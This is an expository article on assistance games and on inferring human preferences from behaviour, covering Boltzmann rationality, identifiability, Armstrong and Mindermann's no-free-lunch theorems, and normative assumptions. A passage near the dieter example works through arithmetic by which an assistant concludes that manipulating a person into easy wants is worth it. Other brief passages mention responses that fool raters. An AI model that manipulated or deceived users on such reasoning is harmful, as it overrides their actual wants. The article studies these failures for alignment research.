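# Identifying human preferences and policies from behaviour when a human and an assistant interact

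## Assistance games and what it means to identify a preference

A machine that helps a person has to find out what she wants, often from little more than her behaviour. A kitchen robot that sees someone fetch flour and butter, for example, might infer that she is baking and get out the mixing bowl. Computer scientists and economists treat this as an inference problem. They make an assumption about how preferences lead to actions, then work out which preferences could have produced the observed behaviour. Sometimes only one answer fits, but often many do, and observing more behaviour does not narrow them down. The problem gets harder when the machine also acts, because people behave differently when they know that something is there to help them.

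The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time. A *reward function* represents what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions; it may be random, giving each action a probability. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. The *value* of an action is the discounted sum of rewards that someone can expect from taking it. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high value under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

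Inverse reinforcement learning on its own has two flaws as a way to build an assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and correctly infers that she wants coffee. If the robot adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of serving her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method normally assumes the person acts efficiently and as if alone, and a person with a robot beside her may do neither.

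### The game

An *assistance game* is a game in which a human and an assistant share one reward, but only the human knows the preferences that fix it. Write θ for those preferences. Before play starts, chance draws θ and an opening situation from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At each step t both see the current situation $s_t$, the human takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant an action $a^A_t$, and the situation changes. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can use θ. The assistant's policy $\pi_A$ can use only the history of situations and actions. Both players want the same quantity to be high:

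$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Two groups developed this model separately. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a person with a hidden goal who follows a fixed policy, one that "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant treats her policy as part of its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player who also chooses a policy, so she can adapt to the assistant.

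For a given human policy $\pi_H$, a solution is an assistant policy that maximizes $J$, which game theorists call a *best response*. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this definition. With $\pi_H$ fixed, θ is a part of the world that the assistant cannot observe, so the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent that acts under uncertainty and updates its beliefs as it goes.

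### Learning the reward first, or while helping

Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 comparison of reward learning and assistance, described the two approaches on the podcast TalkRL. In *reward learning*, the more familiar design, one module estimates what the person wants and passes the estimate, which may be a probability distribution, to another module that acts on it. In *assistance*, a single process both learns and acts, and the assistant seeks information about θ only when it expects to help better afterwards.

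In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust. An assistant can therefore make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it. A reward learner cannot form that plan, because one module asks the questions and another does the baking. It also cannot tell which questions are worth asking. For example, a module that only has to identify θ has reason to ask Alice where she would want to hide if Martians landed, because the answer is a fact about her preferences. An assistant that also plans its own actions can work out that the answer will probably never matter. It can also learn from Alice while they are both working, instead of watching her for one whole session and helping in the next.

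The designs coincide in one case, when the human first communicates without otherwise affecting the world and the assistant then acts without learning anything more. Assistance therefore adds the ability to act while still learning.

The ideal assistants Shah described keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and revise all of them as she moves, which takes a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues proved that even with no randomness in the environment, deciding how well an assistant can do over a limited number of steps is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The designer also has to supply a model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) prefer assistance games to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, partly because raters can reward a response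 that fools them, whereas the score in an assistance game depends on θ itself. But they acknowledge that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real people.

### Why the assistant needs her policy

Bayes' rule shows where the human model enters. When the human takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the assistant should revise its beliefs by

$$P(\theta\mid a,s)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)$$

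The last factor is her policy, which is how likely she would be to take a given action if she had a given preference. Without knowing her policy, we can't infer anything about her preferences from her actions.

Take a person with two cups in front of her who wants either tea or coffee, with equal prior probability. If she wants tea she reaches for the left cup with probability 0.8, and if she wants coffee, with probability 0.2. She reaches left. The probability of tea is now

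$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

An assistant that assumes the reverse policy, in which she reaches left with probability 0.2 when she wants tea and 0.8 when she wants coffee, concludes from the same reach that the probability of tea is 0.2. Both assistants have done the arithmetic correctly. If a third assumes that she reaches left half the time whatever she wants, its probability of tea stays at 0.5. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) make the general point in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the change in belief depends on the entire human policy as well as on the observed action.

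So the assistant needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences produce actions. The most common one makes the human *Boltzmann-rational*, or noisily rational. Let $Q(s,a;\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ to someone with preferences θ. Then

$$\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

Better actions are more likely, but bad ones still happen. The rationality parameter β sets how often she chooses badly. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action, or splits her choices evenly among the best if several tie. If the right cup is worth 1 to the tea drinker and the wrong one 0, a β of about 1.39 means she chooses the right cup with probability 0.8.

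Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour that is either random or perfectly optimal. Random behaviour looks the same whatever the person wants. If the person always chooses the best action, an observer can tell which action that is but not how much better it is than the others, so many different preferences lead to the same choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this in simulation, with a robot that watched a demonstration on a grid and then took over the task. They varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and the robot's mistakes lost the least reward at an intermediate setting.

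### The circle

In the cup example, her policy was given. In a real interaction, she may choose it with the assistant in mind, and then each side's best policy depends on the other's.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot goes second and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response is to make 90 staples if she makes two staples, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

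If θ is 0.49, making two staples earns her 1.02 immediately, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. Making one of each earns her only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's interpretation was the best possible for a person who ignores the robot, but its response gives her a reason to take it into account. Once she does, the robot is wrong to infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5.

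In this case the two soon stop adjusting to each other, since the robot's replies remain best after she adapts. But there can be more than one such stable outcome. Suppose the woman with the cups does not care which one she touches and reaches only to signal which drink she wants. She can reach left for tea or left for coffee, and either works perfectly if the assistant reads it the way she means it. Each of these pairings is a *convention*, and the shared reward favours neither. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that actions both earn reward and carry information. For the same reason, a human who plays better alone need not get better results with an assistant, as *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) found.

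The usual solution is for the designer to assume a human policy and have the assistant play its best response to it, so the result depends on that assumption.

### Predicting, knowing and helping

An assistant can predict what a person will do, know what she wants, or help her, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

In the cups example, suppose she wants the same drink every morning and each reach is an independent draw. After ten mornings, with eight reaches to the left and two to the right, an assistant that assumes the correct policy for her puts the odds of tea at 4,096 to 1. An assistant that assumes the reversed policy puts the same odds on coffee, and more mornings will make it more confident.

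Suppose an assistant considers both policies equally likely. A tea drinker with the original policy and a coffee drinker with the reversed one behave identically every morning. The assistant can learn that she reaches left four times in five, and so come to predict her almost perfectly, but its probability that she prefers tea will stay at 0.5 however long it watches. Similarly, a perfect optimiser of one reward behaves just like a perfect anti-optimiser of its opposite, an example that came up when Shah discussed the learning of human biases on the podcast AXRP (2020).

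A quantity is *identifiable* if, under given assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. It is *partially identifiable* if such data would only narrow it down to a set of alternatives that no amount of the same data could distinguish. If the policy is known, the drink is identifiable from reaches. If the policy could be either of the two, reaches only narrow the possibilities to two pairs: tea with the original policy, or coffee with the reversed one. When the policy is known, the 0.8 after a single reach reflects only a lack of data, and another week of mornings will resolve the uncertainty. When the policy is unknown, more reaches will leave the probability at 0.5, and changing it requires a different kind of evidence, such as seeing her pour a drink away, or a further assumption.

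Even the human's policy is only partly observable. It specifies what she would do under every θ, but she has only one θ. Watching her can show how she acts on the preferences she has, in the situations that come up. An observer can only guess how she would reach if she wanted the other drink, or infer it from how other people act.

### Low regret without the answer

How well an assistant helps has a separate measure, *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that could have been followed. Papers differ on what counts as "best". Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with an oracle that knows the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the human and assistant with the best pair of policies in hindsight, where the assistant still sees only the human's actions. The second standard is easier to meet. If a person has three possible goals but only two gestures, no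 pair of policies can convey all three, so the best pair has no regret by the second standard but may have a lot by the first.

An assistant can achieve low regret without finding out what the person wants. Fern and colleagues prove this for a setting in which the assistant offers a shortcut before each of the person's steps, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. She accepts the offer if it suits her goal, and loses nothing if it doesn't. The assistant always offers the step that suits the largest share of the goals that still fit what she has done, so each refusal rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, she can refuse at most nine offers before the assistant stops making mistakes. If several folders lie down the same path, the assistant can make every offer correctly and never learn which one she was heading for. It does still need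 a model of her behaviour, because the proof assumes it knows which steps she would accept for each goal.

Turner and colleagues go further and let the assistant learn nothing at all until the human announces her reward function. If she has the same chance $p$ of doing so at every step, the assistant should meanwhile act as if its reward in situation $s$ were

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s)\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

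with the averages taken over the reward functions she might have. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most that the assistant could achieve from $s$ if the reward were $R$, so the second term pays it to keep its options open. An idle taxi driver who waits where many likely fares are close is doing much the same. Tiomkin, Kıcıman and colleagues (2020) drop the inference of goals altogether and reward the assistant for increasing the human's own control over her surroundings. That avoids having to list her possible goals, though it gives the assistant no reason to hand her tea rather than coffee.

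Laidlaw and colleagues tested help under uncertainty at a much larger scale, in the building game Minecraft. Their assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. A simulated human working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human needed only 158 actions. Some of the work, such as digging out the foundation once the human has marked its outline, requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a lot.

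## A human of unknown rationality

An assistant that knew its user's *planner*, the map from her reward function to her policy, could use it to infer what she wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that an assistant that assumes nothing about the planner can learn nothing about her preferences from her behaviour, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They also argue that favouring simple explanations does not help, though they prove only part of that argument.

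The question matters because people make systematic mistakes. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, leaves much less ambiguity about a person's preferences, but it allows only for random mistakes. Random mistakes average out, whereas habitual procrastination doesn't. An assistant that expects only random mistakes may conclude from a long run of missed dental appointments that a procrastinator doesn't want healthy teeth.

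### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann place the human in an environment with a set of situations, a finite set of actions, and known probabilities for where each action leads. Her reward function $R$ takes values between −1 and 1. All her foresight, bias and forgetfulness sit in the planner $p$, and all her wants sit in $R$. Her behaviour is then

$$\pi=p(R)$$

and the assistant has to split $\pi$ back into $p$ and $R$. Any pair that satisfies the equation is *compatible* with what she does.

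They make this as easy as possible by giving the assistant the whole of $\pi$. It can then predict every action she will take, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. The policies in the proofs are deterministic and depend only on the current situation. This loses little generality, since a "situation" can include everything that has happened so far.

By Theorem 1, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. The human's behaviour therefore excludes no reward function. It does exclude planners that could never produce $\pi$, but by the second half of the theorem, every other planner produces $\pi$ from some reward function.

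Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged, but it also leaves the order of her preferences unchanged, so an assistant loses nothing by not knowing the scale. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen her act optimally in enough different environments. If she never enters the back room, she may dislike it or may simply have no reason to go that way, and moving the furniture would show which. Observing her in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity about her rationality, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce her observed behaviour in the rearranged house too.

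Bayes' rule makes the gap visible. When the planner is unknown, the probability of her behaviour under a given reward is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

$P(p)$ is the probability of each planner before any observation. The sum cannot be calculated without it, and it cannot be learned from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

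### Half the worst possible regret

An assistant that cannot learn her reward might still be able to act in a way that turns out tolerably under every reward she could have. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how far that can work. The paper studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether the shower really is that good and the reading from baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a signal of this sort, distorted by an unknown planner.

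Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_A,R)$ be the regret of an assistant that follows policy $\pi_A$ when the true reward is $R$. Then for any $\pi_A$,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_A,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst policy does under the worst reward function.

The proof compares each reward $R$ with its negative, $-R$. Suppose the assistant earns $V$ under $R$, where the best policy would earn $M$ and the worst would earn $m$. Its regret is $M-V$. Under $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best and earns $-m$, while the assistant earns $-V$, so its regret is $V-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. If we choose the $R$ with the widest gap between $M$ and $m$, then $M-m$ is the worst regret possible. By Theorem 1,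 the person's behaviour is compatible with both $R$ and $-R$, so the assistant cannot rule out the one that gives it the larger regret.

For example, suppose an assistant has to decide whether to give a guest some cake. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the assistant always serves cake and the guest doesn't want any, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 and its regret is 1 whether or not he wants cake, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

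*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later version of the theorem that allows a much smaller set of possible rewards. If only one of two places gives reward and the assistant cannot tell which, no strategy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half the reward it could have had.

The bound describes the worst case, so an assistant with accurate probabilities for the possible rewards could do far better on average. But it would have to get those probabilities from something other than behaviour. Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising because a signal with unlimited corruption has no connection to the truth. They then assume that designers can guarantee an uncorrupted signal in certain situations. For a human, the equivalent would be a set of situations in which she reliably chooses well.

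### Four wrong explanations of a dieter

Suppose a man on a diet buys fruit at the supermarket but eats cake at parties. Most people would say that he wants to lose weight but gives in when there is cake in front of him. We can call this explanation the endorsed pair, $(\dot p,\dot R)$. The reward function $\dot R$ puts weight loss above sweet food, and the planner $\dot p$ is sensible except that it overrates immediate pleasure.

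Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call *degenerate*, that fit any policy. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the human does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest. A fourth pair, $(-\dot p,-\dot R)$, is not degenerate and reverses the endorsed one. For any planner $p$, the planner $-p$ treats $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$, so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

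| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses | What an assistant would do for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever he wants | Anything, since every outcome is worth 0 |
| Greedy planner, $R_\pi$ | To buy fruit in shops and eat cake at parties, each for its own sake | Perfectly | Hand him fruit in shops and cake at parties |
| Anti-greedy planner, $-R_\pi$ | To avoid everything he does | As badly as possible | Keep him away from both the fruit and the cake |
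| Endorsed pair with both signs reversed | To gain weight | As a weak-willed dieter would if he wanted the opposite | Fatten him up |

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* also uses the greedy pair's construction to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that rewards exactly that behaviour.

As with the two cups, no observation of him can change the odds between these explanations. In a follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a physical theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute that theory without also refuting general relativity, but the choice between them hardly matters, because an engineer would get the same answers from either. But two theories of someone's preferences can agree on every prediction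 and still lead to very different results once a machine acts on them. One reply to the post describes an AI that decides a person's coffee drinking is a mistake. Another AI might decide that her mistake is not taking heroin, since she would behave as if she wanted it once she had tried it.

The problem gets worse if the assistant can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from the sales that they love the product. A person's complete policy includes what she would do after being manipulated, so at least two explanations fit it. She may have been rational throughout, with a reward function that always favoured the product in the world where she saw the adverts, or her wants may have stayed the same and the adverts overrode them. An assistant may act on the first explanation even if it gives that explanation a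 very low probability. Suppose the person gets a reward of 10 if the assistant leaves her alone. If the assistant manipulates her into pursuing something easy, she gets 1,000 if the first explanation is right and 9 if it is wrong. If the first explanation has a 1% chance of being right, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91, which is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates her.

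### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Theorems like these are common in machine learning, and the usual way around them is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the indifferent planner, which is among the simplest options even though it seems contrived.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* $K_L(x)$, the length of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs $x$. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves its probability.

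Any compatible pair contains the policy, because running $p$ on $R$ produces it. And anyone who has the policy needs only a little more code to build a degenerate pair. So a degenerate pair can never be much longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that turns out to be. To make "a little more code" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six *basic operations*:

- $f_1(p)=(p,0)$ gives a planner the zero reward.
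- $f_2(R)=(p_g,R)$ gives a reward function the greedy planner $p_g$.
- $f_3(p,R)=p(R)$ runs the planner on the reward.
- $f_4(p,R)=(-p,-R)$ reverses both signs.
- $f_5(\pi)=p_\pi$ makes the indifferent planner that always returns $\pi$.
- $f_6(\pi)=R_\pi$ makes the reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does.

Combining these functions turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. The combination $F_1=f_1\circ f_5\circ f_3$ runs a pair to get its policy, makes the indifferent planner from that policy and adds the zero reward. Similarly, $F_2=f_2\circ f_6\circ f_3$ yields the greedy pair, $F_3=f_4\circ F_2$ yields the anti-greedy pair, and $F_4=f_4$ just reverses the signs. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four combinations adds more than $c$ bits to the complexity of any pair.

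By Proposition 7, if the language is c-reasonable, all three degenerate pairs are at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The proof applies $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ to the simplest pair, and each adds at most $c$ bits. If the simplest pair takes 10,000,000 bits and $c$ is 100, the greedy pair takes at most 10,000,100.

By Proposition 8, reversing both signs of any compatible pair changes its complexity by at most $c$ bits. Reversing the signs adds at most $c$ bits, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the first reversal can't have removed more than $c$ bits.

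Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so it still counts as simple, and so do the other two degenerate pairs if the planner can read the code of the reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward's does not exclude the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would not exclude mixtures of them. A mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

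### Where the proof stops

Both propositions hold in any c-reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that ordinary languages are c-reasonable with a small $c$. This is easy to believe, because a greedy planner is a loop that stores the best action so far, and reversing a reward takes a minus sign.

But two pairs can both be close to the simplest and still differ greatly in prior weight. If $c$ is 20 bits, the endorsed explanation of the dieter could have a million times the prior weight of its opposite without contradicting Proposition 8. To show that a simplicity prior favours a wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the endorsed pair to be much more complex than the simplest pair. This is their Conjecture 9, which they argue for but don't prove.

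One argument is that human bias is full of detail. In experiments on *anchoring*, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of someone's planner would have to give the size of that effect for that person, explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a classic puzzle about gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular split into planner and reward contains information about whoever made the split, in addition to the information in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple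 rule for making this split without finding one. Economists' best-known attempt, *revealed preference*, assumes that people choose what they want, so it has to treat even their mistakes as what they wanted.

The first of these arguments has a gap. It shows that the endorsed pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, because it comes from a human brain. For the argument to work, the endorsed pair must be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If the brain worked by feeding a set of wants into a planner, that shortest program might contain the planner and the wants, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy, would be slightly longer. Proposition 7 doesn't rule this out. The argument from varying judgements is better, because if two people split the same policy differently, at least one of the splits needs information that the policy doesn't determine. But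 one of the splits could still be the simplest. The conjecture seems likely to be true, mainly because brains don't appear to keep a neat reward function separate from a planner.

Even if the conjecture is false, Proposition 8 implies that the odds between a reward and its opposite would depend on a few bits of programming convention, and no observation of the person could correct those odds.

The choice of language is a weak point in any argument of this kind. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the endorsed pair and all other pairs need enormous programs, though they would need to know the endorsed pair already. Simplicity gives the right answer in that language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

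Reviewers for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, raised some of these doubts in their published reviews. One pointed out that the constant had no upper bound and that the submitted version assumed the endorsed pair is complex even to someone who knows the policy. This reviewer found the reply to the second point convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the regret bound because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. Another objected that the paper made strong claims without human data, and that existing methods perform well enough even when they don't recover the true reward. That last point is a fair defence of using existing methods for a robot that has to copy an expert, but not for an assistant that has to notice when the expert is making a mistake.

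### What people assume about each other

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Nearly everyone would give the same account of the dieter, for example. Since the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake *normative assumptions*. For example, when a man complains about his weight and then eats cake, we assume he has had a lapse. His complaint does not prove it, because speech is behaviour too, and an indifferent planner could produce the same words.

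They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with data, will be enough. One option is to learn the planner from data, starting from noisy rationality, though this approach also needs assumptions.

Their own example uses evidence from inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his betting, that he probably does. Both reward functions lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites.

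If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. In one version she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The normative assumption here is that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, so that the variable called "probability of winning" does represent that probability. The parts of a human brain have no labels, so someone would have to work out what each one represents before we could use this assumption. People would normally settle the question by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but that only works because we already assume she is reasonably competent when she has the facts.

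### Mistakes as the main problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He considers even this "easy" version of the problem wide open.

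He argues that although a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what she would have done. To do better than she would, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and improving the model's accuracy does not help with that. He therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He doubts that writing down all the ways people fall short of rationality would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also does not expect much from asking what the brain optimises, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

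Christiano thinks the problem is solvable in narrow domains. When someone drives from one place to another, it is reasonable to assume that she is roughly rational and that her errors follow a simple pattern. His argument supports this normative assumption. He does not think it would hold for designing a city or running a company, and he offers no replacement for those cases. Progress in cognitive science might provide one, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

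### Charity

Philosophers met this problem well before computer scientists did. W. V. Quine argued that there is no uniquely correct way to translate a foreign speaker's words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the idea from Quine to Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asks what determines what Karl believes, wants and means. This is more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's assistant gets, because it includes the physical state of Karl's brain, but Lewis still thinks we need principles to interpret it.

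Two of Lewis's six principles serve as normative assumptions here. The *Rationalization Principle* fixes the planner by requiring us to give Karl beliefs and desires that make his actions reasonable, ideally the actions with the highest expected utility. The *Principle of Charity* limits the reward function by requiring us to suppose that Karl believes and desires what we think he ought to. Lewis quotes Davidson, who looks for a theory on which the speaker is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In Lewis's refined version, Karl shares our basic values, and his desires differ from ours because his beliefs and training differ. He may have learned to like raw eel, for instance.

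Together, these principles count against most of the wrong explanations of the dieter. The anti-greedy planner fails the Rationalization Principle. A zero reward technically passes, because it makes every action equally good, but it gives him no reason to choose one over another. The greedy pair makes him perfectly rational, so only charity counts against it, since the rest of us don't value buying fruit in shops as an end in itself. Charity also counts against a desire to gain weight in most societies.

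The principles handle the man's lapse less well. If we have to interpret his actions as reasonable, the simplest explanation is that at parties he wants cake more than he wants to be slim. Lewis lets desires change over time and asks only for approximate rationality, so he can allow for weakness of will, but he gives no rule for when to do so, and an assistant needs one to decide whether to pass the man the cake.

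Charity also depends on who applies it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three interpreters with different values would interpret the same woman in three different ways. Lewis anticipated this objection and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for an interpreter, but less reassuring if the interpreter is a machine whose values we are trying to set.

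Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would give interpretation a firmer basis. A theorem by Ethan Bolker shows how to derive someone's degrees of belief and desire from their preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any interpretation based on existing theorems of this kind will leave open what the person believes and desires, fail to apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter can't get. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the second of these problems.

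### Goals that a person pursues better than chance

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a rule that needs no list of human biases. The idea is to credit an agent with a goal if the agent achieves it surprisingly well, given how complicated the goal is. *PreDCA*, an overview of her wider plan written with her feedback, gives the formula

$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi'}\big[\,U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\,\big]}$$

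Here $U$ is a possible goal, $K(U)$ is its complexity, $\pi$ is what the agent does, and $\pi'$ is a policy chosen at random. The denominator is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well. A table does extremely well at the goal of being exactly that table, but a goal that describes the whole table is too complex to get any credit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure, adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, of how strongly behaviour is directed at a given goal.

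To see how the rule works, suppose the dieter faces 20 choices between a slimming option and a fattening one, and picks the slimming option 17 times. If we choose a random policy by tossing a coin for each choice, there are 1,048,576 equally likely policies, and 1,351 of them pick the slimming option at least 17 times. Suppose also that describing either goal, losing weight or gaining it, takes 5 bits, and that listing his choices one by one takes about 20 bits.

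| Possible goal | Chance that a random policy does as well | Complexity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Exactly what he did | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 1 |
| The opposite of what he did | 1 | 20 bits | about 1 in a million |
| To lose weight | 1 in 776 | 5 bits | 24 |
| To gain weight | nearly 1 | 5 bits | 1/32 |

Losing weight is the most likely reward, and its opposite is hundreds of times less likely. So the rule can separate a reward from its negative, which simplicity alone could not do. It can do so because it adds a normative assumption about the planner, that people are better than chance at getting what they want. An anti-greedy planner is as bad as possible at this, so the rule gives it almost no probability.

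The overview also addresses manipulation by defining the user as she was before the AI started running, so the AI can't gain anything by changing what she wants afterwards.

The rule does worse when mistakes follow a pattern. In the table, his three lapses have no pattern. Suppose instead that all three happen at parties, and that the goal "lose weight, but eat cake at parties" takes 10 bits to describe. This goal fits all 20 of his choices, which only one random policy in 1,048,576 would do, so its weight is 1,024. That is more than 40 times the weight of the goal "lose weight". The party goal is $R_\pi$ with a shorter description, so the rule again favours the greedy pair, in which he is perfectly rational and wants the cake.

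## A noisily rational human who acts alone

An assistant that knows a person's planner has an easier task than the one Armstrong and Mindermann set. Suppose it knows that she is noisily rational and how noisy she is, and it watches her act alone. Her behaviour then rules out most reward functions, normally including the exact opposite of the true one. But it leaves one number undetermined for every situation she can be in, and an assistant may need those numbers to help her.

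### Why noise helps

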